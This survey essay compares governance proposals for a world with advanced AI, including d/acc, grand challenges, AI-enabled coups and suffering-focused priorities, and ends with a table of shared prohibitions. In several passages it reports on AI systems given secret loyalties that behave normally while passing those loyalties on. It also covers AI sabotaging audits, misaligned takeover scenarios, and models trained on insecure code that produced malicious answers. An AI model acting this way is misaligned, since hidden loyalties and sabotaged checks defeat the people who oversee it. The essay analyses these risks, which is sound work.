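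Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It attributed the rise to cheap models combined with widely available hacking software. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin 2026) adds that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that the agency still thought established security practices worked. But careless organizations now had less time to fix their mistakes. After the December test, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risks for every organization.

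The tools for defense are improving quickly, but many organizations don't use even the old ones, which is a problem for a program that relies on voluntary adoption. An attacker can choose the least protected hospital in the country, so defenders have to persuade every hospital to update. Buterin's liability rule would help, though it would also make d/acc less voluntary.

### When defense has nothing to work with

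A misaligned superintelligence might defeat all of these measures at once. Buterin addressed this concern in his 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. In one version of it, AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario makes the leading AI vastly more capable while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

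Buterin says this can work only if the leading AI doesn't control all the world's police and other physical security, can't disable every country's defenses by hacking, and doesn't persuade people that they need no defenses. He thinks the defenses don't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

Critics reply that the second-strongest AI may not be on humanity's side. In the scenario, all the best systems belong to one coalition, and those systems could leave out a crucial defense or build it badly. Having more developers might not help, because developers use similar methods and data and could all make the same mistake. Suppose ten developers each had a 50 percent chance of building a misaligned system. If their chances were independent, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 0.1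 percent. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would be 50 percent, however many developers there were.

Buterin partly accepts this. He writes that defense is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and concludes that people should spread the technology more widely and slow down the most dangerous AI. His position is consistent, but it makes d/acc depend on AI improving gradually. In 2023 he warned that a self-improving AI might pull ahead very quickly, after which nothing could restore the balance. If that happened, only the pause could help, and governments would have to use it in time.

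Buterin admits that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life, for which nobody has a countermeasure. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, so immune systems might not recognize them. He answers that mirror life could not kill everyone suddenly, and that it is easier to see how both sides could defend against it, but he doesn't describe a defense. Some of his existing proposals would still help, since air filters catch particles whatever their chemistry, but nobody can filter the air over the world's farmland.

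Buterin told 80,000 Hours that defenders can survive a field in which attackers have the advantage, because other fields can make up for it. Cannons made castles useless, but he doubts that war as a whole favors attackers more now than it did 1,000 years ago. This works when the defender has another way to counter the same threat. Secure computers would not protect anyone from a disease that destroyed crops, and if no other defense existed, people would have to stop anyone from making the organism.

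## A list of challenges beyond misaligned AI: MacAskill and Moorhouse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, lists engineered plagues and uncontrolled AI alongside questions like who may mine the asteroids, whether a software mind may vote, and what happens if a president's robot army obeys only the president. Buterin's defenses protect people from attacks but would not settle these questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that everything depends on alignment, with humanity either failing at it and losing control for good, or succeeding and having AI solve its other problems.

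### Why a century might fit into a decade

The list is long because a century of discoveries in ten years would bring a century of problems with it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worked out their growth figures in early 2025. The computing power behind the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these trends amount to more than a tenfold improvement each year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about as fast. Companies also had about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year, so they could run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies. That is growth of 2,400 percent a year, 600 times as fast as the growth in the number of human researchers, which is about 4 percent a year.

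To estimate how much research a century of progress in a decade would take, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and *α* is a constant. The exponent on *S* is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent on *A* is negative because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5. To keep up that pace for a decade, it must then grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, a further factor of 1.4^10 ≈ 29. The total increase is about 620-fold.

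Their conservative forecast far exceeds this. It assumes that training runs stop getting bigger, that AI doesn't speed up its own development in a self-sustaining way, and that other improvements slow by about 30 percent. Once AI research effort matched the human effort, it would still grow about fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade. Because researchers would have to wait for equipment and slow experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the forecast growth.

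But the margin depends on the model. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favorable one, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and must wait for one experiment to finish before starting the next. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times as fast as now, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that the acceleration has begun in AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about biology.

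Industrial growth could accelerate too. In one of their examples, a $100,000 robot replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. It works about five times as many hours, so its labor is worth $250,000 a year. It costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could spend the returns on more robots. An economy that grew this way could soon build far more nuclear warheads than exist today, or large factories in space.

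### Ten challenges, only some of which call for bans

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a "grand challenge" as a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from painless human extinction to a civilization in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. They discuss ten such challenges. The measures they suggest show roughly which ones call for a prohibition, which for an institution, and which only for preparation, though they don't sort the challenges this way themselves.

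| Challenge | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Someone deliberately gives a powerful AI destructive goals | A prohibition on releasing models that fail safety tests |
| Highly destructive technologies | Enough insect-sized killer drones for everyone on Earth fit in one large aircraft hangar | Mostly preparation: protective suits, germ-killing lamps, tracking of new pathogens |
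| Concentration of power | Leaders use an automated army to overthrow a democracy | A prohibition on AI help with power grabs, and institutions that keep AI in many hands |
| Value lock-in | Believers alter their own brains, and their children's, to make doubt almost impossible | Institutions, above all a careful design for any world government |
| AI agents and digital minds | Software voters copy themselves before an election | Prohibitions on some kinds of minds, and institutions that protect the rights of others |
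| Space | One company builds industry beyond Earth and outgrows every country | A prohibition, perhaps temporary, on claims and interstellar missions without wide consent |
| Competitive pressures | A group that doesn't mind dying threatens to release a plague unless others pay | Institutions, including agreements that AI negotiators help to reach |
| Damage to public reasoning | People grow so wary of AI persuasion that they ignore good arguments too | Preparation: AI systems that check facts and build up a record of accurate forecasts |
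| Abundance | A few owners keep nearly all the new wealth | Institutions, such as advance agreements to share the gains |
| Unknown unknowns | A discovery overturns the plans for everything above | Only preparation: better decision-making in general |

Only four of the ten challenges clearly need a prohibition. No law could forbid a society from ignoring good advice, and a ban is a clumsy way to ensure that new wealth reaches everyone. Some of the bans would not apply at first. A rule on space resources, for example, might take effect only once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

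The remedies can also conflict. Merging all AGI work into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give whoever ran the project enormous power. Legal rights might make digital minds less likely to rebel, because they could pursue their goals openly. But these rights would also give AI systems more power to begin with and might rule out some methods of aligning them. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that focusing on one danger as if it were the only one could make matters worse.

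### What can wait for superintelligence

A skeptic could accept the whole list and still work only on alignment, expecting an aligned superintelligence to handle those challenges better than people can today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting is often sensible. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in paying for a bigger manual search for new drugs now, except to help patients in the meantime. They would start early on a problem in any of these cases:

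- It will arrive before superintelligence can help with it.
- The best chance to deal with it will disappear before then.
- Early work could make good AI advice available sooner, improve it, or give more people access to it.

Nanotechnology could produce new weapons as well as medicines, but preparing for it can mostly wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in the period of rapid progress, when AI could presumably design safeguards far better than today's engineers can. They would still like a few people to become experts now, because it might affect other challenges.

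A small group could seize power without superintelligence. It would need only AI good enough to do the work of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who are already powerful than seize power from nothing. A later superintelligence could not be counted on to restore the old balance of power, since the plotters would control it.

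The chance to prevent such a coup may disappear even sooner. Nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government, partly because hardly anyone knows who would be in the group. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls. As the likely winners become easier to identify, they will have more reason to resist restrictions.

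The veil also affects agreements between states. Suppose a state values its share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that half is worth √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and everything is worth 1. If the alternative were to win everything or get nothing, it would prefer an agreed half as long as its chance of winning was below 71 percent. Once a leading state thought its chance was higher than that, perhaps years before the race was over, it would refuse to sign. Offering it 80 percent of the resources would raise the threshold to 89 percent. Even a state that had signed might break its promise after winning, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

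Large-scale settlement of space may come late, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new international agreements on space by around 2027. The last agreement of comparable importance has lasted almost 60 years. Diplomats could therefore decide some of the rules for space before any AI can give them very good advice.

The decision to leave nanotechnology for later also depends on preventing a coup, because it makes sense only if the people who end up controlling superintelligence want to protect everyone else.

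### How AI removes the need for accomplices

Coup plotters and dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could remove this obstacle, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). As a simple illustration, suppose a plot fails if any member refuses to take part, and each is 95 percent likely to go along. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If it needs five people and an AI workforce, the chance is about 77 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, so their choices aren't independent, but when a plot needs fewer people, fewer can still stop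 it by refusing.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone involved in building an AI might give it a secret loyalty, and the AI could then behave normally for years while armies and ministries came to depend on it. If that AI helped design its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Or a few people at a company or government agency might have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

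Proposals with a single prohibition do little to prevent coups. MIRI's treaty would keep AI from becoming much more capable, which might prevent some coups, but it has no rule about whom an automated army must obey. A pivotal act could make a coup easier, since it requires a small group to have AI that no one else can match.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* thinks that an attempted human coup would make an AI takeover much easier. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and they couldn't easily use people to control the systems at the same time. The commenter also sees some truth in the view that a human coup would at least show that the AI obeyed somebody. The argument about takeover is persuasive, and it gives even people who worry only about uncontrolled AI a reason to add human coups to their list.

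Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers and governments to forbid AI from helping with coups, auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful systems. The rule against helping with coups is hard to write. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president, and receives an order that may violate the Constitution. Its developers have to decide in advance how sure it must be of a violation before it refuses. Refusing too readily could paralyze an elected government, but refusing only when certain could let a careful usurper succeed by making each step arguably legal.

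The rule also has to bind the people with the most power to change it. A government planning a coup could not be relied on to audit its own army, so at least some auditors would have to be independent of it.

### An earlier list and a later one

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) made an earlier list of this kind in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, with twelve aims for a world about to develop superintelligence. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with different political philosophies, without trying to find the correct philosophy. For example, how much weight should someone who now gives a certain weight to economic equality give it in a world where machines do nearly all the work? They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change for each starting point instead of a single destination.

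The aims fall into four groups:

- **Efficiency:** rapid progress, AI safety, little chaos, and drastic measures to stabilize the world if it would otherwise face catastrophe.
- **Allocation:** benefits for everyone exposed to the risk, a small share of resources for causes that few people oppose, and no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power.
- **Population:** no mistreatment of digital minds, and limits on how fast people and digital minds can multiply.
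- **Process:** wise and technically competent leadership, fast decisions, and rules that can adapt.

Their case for sharing the benefits of superintelligence starts with the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk, so fairness requires that she also receive some of the benefits. Giving each of 7.6 billion people an income of $40,000 would cost about $300 trillion a year, which is only 5 percent of the output of an economy 75 times as large as the world's in 2017. At that level of wealth, whether the rich give anything matters more than how generous they are.

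The emergency measures come closest to a list of prohibitions. They might include a singleton, intensive worldwide surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, but only if failures of global coordination would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The reasoning is similar to that in Bostrom's vulnerable world paper.

But some of the twelve aims conflict. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security could let rulers stay in power without support from the elite or the public, and so keep more of the country's wealth. They also want a political system that can change constitutions quickly and impose global rules, and they suggest that it might help if somebody had a decisive advantage to use in an emergency. These powers would also be useful to anyone planning a coup. The paper leaves concrete proposals to later research, so it doesn't explain how to create emergency powers without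 that risk.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn repeatedly say that their list is incomplete. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a LessWrong post, finds it unclear how much of the full list they think they have found, and why their list was worth publishing so early.

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) is more practical and lists eight projects that people could start now. Its top-ranked project is an independent organization that would test the character of AI systems, including whether they refuse to help with power grabs. Another group would check models for sabotage and hidden loyalties. It would also test whether a secretly loyal AI could sabotage those checks, which is a serious possibility if companies use AI to audit AI.

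A third organization would make deals with AI systems that might be misaligned but are still too weak to take over. It would never lie to them, and would hold money in escrow to reward those that admitted their real goals and helped with alignment. This assumes that such an AI wants something people can safely give it.

The last project is a coalition of AI researchers who would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed agreed red lines. Companies can't easily replace these researchers now, but will be able to once AI does their jobs. The open letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026 shows that many are willing to speak up together, although signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job.

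Forethought is less sure about its proposed space institute, because space might not matter until late in the transition. The institute's policies could include a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern across such distances, or until a fixed date such as 2100.

### Does a longer list make the world safer?

Few people work on any of these problems, so a longer list could take effort away from the worst of them. The threshold of one part in a thousand is low, and a list of ten headings doesn't show how far each problem exceeds it. If better policies could halve Ord's 1-in-10 risk from unaligned AI, for example, the expected value of the future would rise by about 5 percent of its full potential, or fifty times the threshold.

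MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation helps with several challenges at once. For example, better advice from AI can help an official both in a pandemic and in negotiations over a space treaty. They also think we would lose little by doing much of this work even if the intelligence explosion never came, and they agree that AI takeover still gets too little attention. Their reply is a good defense of general preparation, but a weaker one of specialized work such as training space lawyers.

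Some items would lose their importance if alignment failed. No human would benefit from fair rules for asteroid mining under a hostile superintelligence. If alignment has a 90 percent chance of failing, such rules have a tenth of the value they would have if success were certain, compared with nine-tenths if the chance of failure is 10 percent. Yudkowsky could therefore ignore space law, and MacAskill could work on it, without disagreeing about space. But this objection doesn't apply to coups, which could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

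A long list might also justify a very powerful enforcer. One authority that enforced all four kinds of prohibition would have to test AI models, inspect armies, search private computers for forbidden minds and approve rocket launches. Anyone who captured it would have the kind of concentrated power that the list is meant to prevent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't propose such an authority, and they warn that a world government's constitution could last an extremely long time. In their plan, developers would teach AI to refuse to help with power grabs, digital minds might bring claims in court, and countries would negotiate over space. They also want to spread data centers and the chip industry across several democracies. Because the work would be divided, someone who captured one institution would not control the others.

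The division works less well where a single violator could defeat everyone else. If robot factories can multiply as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, a country that broke the rules on space might soon outgrow the countries meant to stop it. In September 2026, Forethought published an essay on using superintelligent surveillance to prevent "galactic anarchy", with a night watchman on every probe. Whoever controlled those watchmen could decide who may settle the galaxy.

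## Proposals that put preventing extreme suffering first

A settled galaxy could hold far more happiness and far more suffering than Earth does. Ord would count losing that happiness as an existential catastrophe. People with a suffering-focused ethics, which puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, worry most about s-risks, the risks of astronomical suffering.

Few people think it is a tragedy that no one is living happily on Mars, but if a billion people were in agony there, it would be an emergency. Some people conclude that creating happy lives has little or no moral importance. Others think it has some, but that extreme suffering matters much more. Someone who wants a large, flourishing future would answer that an empty Mars is a missed opportunity, and that a billion good lives there would be worth having even if a few settlers suffered.

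In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor describe this disagreement with a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness that would make up for a given amount of suffering. Suppose two people agree on every fact and expect the future to contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If one thinks 10 units of happiness make up for one of suffering, and the other thinks it takes 1,000, the first will judge that future well worth having and the second will judge it worse than no future at all.

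Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more, but they reject the million-to-one ratio that some prominent effective altruists gave them. They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, a few of which win a utopia while others win a horror. In their view, people with suffering-focused values should try to prevent the horrors instead of doing as much as possible to prevent extinction.

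An s-risk can exist even in a future that most people would call wonderful. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. There would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, but the unhappy beings would still outnumber the people alive today by more than a million billion to one. Althaus and Gloor call this an s-risk but not an existential risk, since nearly all of the future's potential survives.

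### Weighing extinction against suffering

Some policies reduce one of these risks but increase the other. For example, disaster shelters might let a few thousand people survive a plague and rebuild, but Althaus and Gloor suspect that the rebuilt civilization might have worse values and worse arms races than the present one.

Suppose a shelter program cuts the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point but raises the risk of astronomical suffering by 0.1 point. Because the reduction is 10 times the increase, the program is worth having only if astronomical suffering is less than 10 times as bad as extinction, where the badness of each is how much worse it is than a good future.

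The exchange rate between happiness and suffering determines whether the shelter program raises the expected value of the future. Suppose a good future contains 100 units of happiness, extinction leaves nothing, and the s-risk outcome contains 100 units of suffering and no happiness. The shelters lower the probability of extinction by 1 percentage point, of which 0.9 goes to the good future and 0.1 to the s-risk outcome. If it takes *r* units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, the program changes the expected value of the future by 0.9 − 0.1*r*.

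| Happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering | Change in expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 |
| 5 | +0.4 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 100 | −9.1 |

The program breaks even at 9 rather than 10 because the s-risk outcome also lacks the happiness of a good future. The result depends just as much on the 0.1-point increase in s-risk, which is an invented figure. If the shelters raised s-risk by only 0.01 point, they would be worth having unless the s-risk outcome was at least 100 times as bad as extinction. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so two people with the same values could still disagree about real shelters.

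### Five things to prevent

No researcher who works mainly on s-risks appears to have published a full design for a post-AGI order. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026 in *Research*. Most of its current work concerns malicious traits in AI models and bargaining between AI systems. Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) argues that preventing s-risks is a sound priority, according to Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023). The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) announces plans for more research, a fellowship for newcomers and a book by Magnus Vinding, but does not propose a system of government.

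The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, suffering that is a side effect of some other large project, and suffering from natural processes. These categories and these researchers' other stated priorities suggest five things that an order would have to prevent.

One possible source of extreme suffering is conflict between powerful AI systems, especially threats. An AI that cares about others is vulnerable to a rival that threatens to torment digital minds. If the rival had bound itself to carry out the threat and the AI still refused its demands, the rival would torment those minds even though neither side gained from it. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

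Two AI systems could commit to incompatible demands without either wanting a fight. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, Anthony DiGiovanni imagines that each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might therefore lock in the demand before finding out that the other had too. The demands would then add up to 120 percent, and neither successor could back down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI could help settle disputes, but that people will also use it to gain an advantage, which could make conflicts faster and larger.

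The order would also have to keep power away from sadists and fanatics. Today a torturer can hurt only the people within reach, and their suffering ends when they die. Someone who ran a large data center could copy digital victims, restart them and have machines do the torturing. A ruler who believed heretics deserved eternal punishment could try to inflict it.

The cruelty might also come from the AI. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk and elsewhere trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases, including malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans. In a later experiment, training a model on unpopular tastes in music and architecture was enough to make about 16 percent of its answers misaligned. These results show that training can produce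 malice the developers never intended, though giving malicious answers is very different from having a lasting desire to hurt people.

A third danger is the mass creation of digital minds that suffer. Even an AI that isn't cruel would create them for the slightest benefit to its goals if it had no concern for suffering. Althaus and Gloor mention fleets of robot workers and scientific simulations of Earth's past, either of which might contain minds that can feel. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes trillions of artificial minds doing computational work under terrible conditions. Evolution is a partial precedent, since it made animals suffer enormously without any aim of doing so.

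Expanding into space without safeguards could multiply all of this. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argues that colonizing space would probably increase total suffering. Settlers who ran factory farms on Earth might run them on a million planets, and a government on Earth would learn about new abuses in a distant star system only years later. In a race like the one Hanson modeled, settlers who stopped to protect the minds they created would fall behind those who didn't.

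The last item is AI that nearly matches human values but fails badly. Suppose its makers want it to create as many happy minds as possible, but it slightly misunderstands happiness. It might fill the galaxy with minds that suffer, while an AI with an unrelated goal would have less reason to create minds at all. An AI that has learned to care about people is also a better target for threats.

Alignment research could therefore increase suffering if it often came close without succeeding. To take invented numbers, suppose an uncontrolled AI would cause 1 unit of suffering, a near miss 20 units and a fully aligned AI none. If the chances of these outcomes are 60, 2 and 38 percent, the expected suffering is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 unit. If research changes the chances to 50, 3 and 47 percent, success becomes much more likely, but the expected suffering rises to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 units. However, alignment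 work that targeted the worst failures could lower the chance of a near miss. A plan like MIRI's, in which the first AI has one limited task and no theory of human happiness, would avoid much of this danger.

### What moves up and what moves down

MacAskill and Moorhouse already include space and digital minds among their grand challenges. The s-risk researchers add the near miss, malicious traits in AI, and hasty commitments that rule out peaceful bargaining later.

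DiGiovanni would address those commitments with what he calls safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever its original strategy was. One example is simulated conflict. Suppose two AI systems both claim an asteroid belt worth 100 to each of them. The first would win a war with 60 percent probability, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. The expected value of war is 60 − 30 = 30 for the first and 40 − 30 = 10 for the second. If they instead simulated the war and gave the belt to the simulated winner, their expected values would be 60 and 40, and they would not have to agree on a fair split.

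Another method is to give an AI a surrogate goal. For example, its makers might design it to care slightly more about preventing the shredding of a certain stack of blank paper than about preventing the torment of digital minds. An extortionist would then threaten to shred the paper instead of tormenting digital minds. The AI would concede as much as it would without the surrogate goal, but if it refused, the extortionist would shred the paper and nobody would suffer.

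Both methods may encourage risk-taking, as insurance can. If a failed negotiation does less harm, each side may demand more, and the other may then refuse to take part. DiGiovanni thinks AI systems would each choose to use these methods under some conditions, but he regards several of the assumptions as unsettled.

He also points out that a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, and if a war then killed every human, it could never get that approval. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask, though a misaligned AI might try to use the exception as a loophole.

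Weapons that could only kill people rank lower on a suffering-focused list than on Ord's. A plague that killed everyone would be horrific, but it would leave nobody to spread suffering through the galaxy. A plague that killed almost everyone is harder to rank, because the survivors might rebuild a crueler civilization. Althaus and Gloor think efforts to stabilize the world plausibly improve both humanity's chances of survival and the quality of the future.

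Uncontrolled superintelligence remains near the top of the list of things to prevent, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky's main concern is that it would kill everyone. For suffering-focused proposals, what it did afterwards could matter even more, because almost any powerful AI would have a reason to gather resources from space. An AI could therefore cause both human extinction and an s-risk.

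Ordinary improvements can also rank below a small reduction in the risk of astronomical suffering. Suppose a future confined to Earth would contain 1 unit of suffering, a future of astronomical suffering would contain a million, and each has a 10 percent chance. Turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units in expectation, while cutting the chance of astronomical suffering from 10 to 9 percent would prevent 10,000.

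### When the order itself is the danger

Most proposals treat stability as a benefit once the worst threats have passed. For someone concerned with s-risks (risks of extreme suffering), stability is good only if the order does not protect something terrible. A singleton ruled by a sadist would obviously do so, but a peaceful order that most people liked could too.

In a very generous form of Drexler's Paretotopia, each of ten billion people would get a star system and could do as they pleased there. If one person in 100,000 used theirs to torment digital minds, this would happen in 100,000 star systems. Nobody would have a reason to go to war over it, and good defenses would keep out anyone who wanted to help the victims. To prevent it, the order would need inspectors even in places where no citizen's safety was at stake.

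A single authority could prevent rivals from threatening one another with mass suffering, while an order with several great powers would have to rely on bargaining. But if the single authority were itself cruel, its victims would have no outside help. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on cooperation and conflict treats the safest distribution of power as an open question. So a suffering-focused order would have no obvious enforcer, even if everyone agreed on the five prohibitions.

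Ord's long reflection offers less protection against s-risks than it might seem to. Its defenders can say that humanity should survive first, and that wise descendants could later decide not to settle space if suffering turned out to matter most. Survival keeps that option open only if people who would choose it still have the power to do so. A future in which careful and compassionate people control everything is already one of the least likely to contain an s-risk. Most of the danger is in futures where something goes wrong before such people are in charge, or where they never are.

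### How likely is an s-risk?

A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda objected that few paths to an s-risk seem plausible. He argued that an AI indifferent to people would have no particular reason to want them to suffer rather than not exist, and that there is little reason to expect a cruel AI. He thought conflict and threats were the most plausible exceptions.

Another commenter replied that suffering could occur without anyone intending it. If an intergalactic civilization used 0.01 percent of its resources for nature simulations or very realistic video games whose characters could suffer, the total could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that share would equal the output of ten million stars. The first commenter then clarified that he had meant the biggest kinds of s-risk, in which something actively tries to produce suffering.

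Althaus and Gloor add that many unlikely paths can add up to a substantial chance. If there were 20 independent paths, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one coming true would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. At 0.01 percent each, it would be only 0.2 percent, and people can lengthen the list by imagining more paths. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss s-risks just because each story about them sounds far-fetched, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Much also depends on whether digital minds can feel at all.

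Althaus and Gloor also concede that an indifferent AI could accidentally create happy minds as well as suffering ones. This matters less to someone who gives suffering extra weight, but it gives others good reason to be less alarmed by the possibility of accidental digital minds.

### Can anyone reduce the risk now?

Even a serious risk might be too distant for anyone to influence. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself published a strong version of this objection in 2025. *Bracketing Cluelessness* argues that people often have no good way to tell which action has the best consequences in the far future. Two ways of setting aside the effects they are clueless about would favor helping people in the near term.

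Althaus and Gloor argued in 2016 that avoiding bad outcomes may be easier than creating a utopia. Creating a utopia requires getting almost everything right, while a safeguard may only have to block one kind of disaster. The argument seems reasonable for a specific failure, such as an AI that learns to enjoy cruelty, but less so for the effects of a new world order over millions of years.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's experiments address current problems. One method, inoculation prompting, trains a model on flawed data with an instruction asking for the bad behavior. The model then shows much less of that behavior when the instruction is absent. According to the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Anthropic found that a similar technique also helps against models that cheat on their tasks. But a 2026 study on the Center's list found that prompts resembling the instruction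 can still bring the bad behavior back.

Such work could give developers practical ways to make AI less malicious, even if it never prevents an s-risk. The Center acknowledges that its efforts could do harm, and part of its research is on how to tell when they might. DiGiovanni therefore wants to correct narrow mistakes in how AI systems reason about bargaining rather than change their bargaining behavior in general.

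### Compromise with people who want a large future

The most disturbing objection is that someone who thinks the future will contain too much suffering might welcome human extinction, or even try to cause it. Others would have good reason to treat such a person as an enemy.

The s-risk researchers reject this course. Althaus and Gloor want people who share their concern to cooperate closely with those who work to prevent extinction. Tomasik would try to make an intergalactic future good if it happens, without opposing other people's hopes of settling space. People who put preventing suffering first can also believe they have a duty not to destroy other people's lives and plans. Anyone unsure which moral view is right has a reason to give some weight to several.

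Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, stresses that measures against one risk may increase another. People seeking a compromise could look for a version of each policy that avoids this. Suppose the builders in the shelter example spend part of the budget on preserving democratic institutions and agreements against arms races. The project then cuts extinction risk by 0.95 points instead of 1, but it also cuts s-risk by 0.05 points instead of raising it by 0.1. People who mainly want humanity to survive lose a twentieth of their gain, and people who mainly want to prevent suffering now benefit too.

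Making AI more cooperative, keeping sadists out of power and preventing arms races would appeal both to people who put preventing suffering first and to people who hope for trillions of happy lives. The two groups would find it harder to agree on space settlement. Someone who thinks settlement will do more harm than good might want a permanent ban, which people hoping for trillions of happy lives would regard as a catastrophe. The groups could agree to delay settlement until there were enforceable protections for digital minds, but they would still disagree about how much suffering was acceptable once it began. People who put suffering first are also few, so they would depend on the goodwill of a much larger group to keep the protections in place.

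## Which prohibitions the proposals share

People who want to prevent suffering and people who want a large, happy future disagree about settling space, but both would keep sadists out of power. The table below compares all the proposals in this way to show how many rules they share. N means "named", I means "implied", O means "met by means other than prohibition", and a dash means "absent".

| Danger | Singleton | AI Nanny | Pivotal act | Ban treaties | MAIM | Existential security | Paretotopia | d/acc | Grand challenges | Suffering-focused |
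|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence no one controls | I | I | N | N | N | N | O | O | N | N |
| 2. Rival AI projects | I | I | N | N | N | – | O | – | – | – |
| 3. Mass-destruction weapons in many hands | N | I | – | O | N | N | N | O | O | – |
| 4. Arms races and war between major powers | N | I | I | I | O | N | N | O | O | O |
| 5. Seizure of power by a small group | N | I | – | O | – | I | – | O | N | N |
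| 6. Early choices that cannot be undone | – | I | O | O | I | N | – | – | O | O |
| 7. Races to claim space | N | I | – | – | – | I | O | – | N | N |
| 8. Competition against what people value | N | – | – | – | – | O | – | – | O | I |
| 9. Extreme suffering | – | – | – | – | – | I | – | – | N | N |
| 10. Abuse by the enforcer | O | N | O | N | O | O | O | O | O | I |

The singleton column combines Bostrom's 2005 essay with his later paper on the vulnerable world. Its N for weapons in many hands comes from the later paper, because the essay mentions new weapons only as a reason to avoid arms races. The ban-treaty column follows MIRI's draft, and the existential-security column combines Ord's plan with MacAskill's viatopia. The last column uses the five things a suffering-focused order would have to prevent.

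### Codes that a reader might dispute

The grand challenges get an O for weapons. Their source, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, has a heading for highly destructive technologies but mostly recommends preparing for them instead of banning them.

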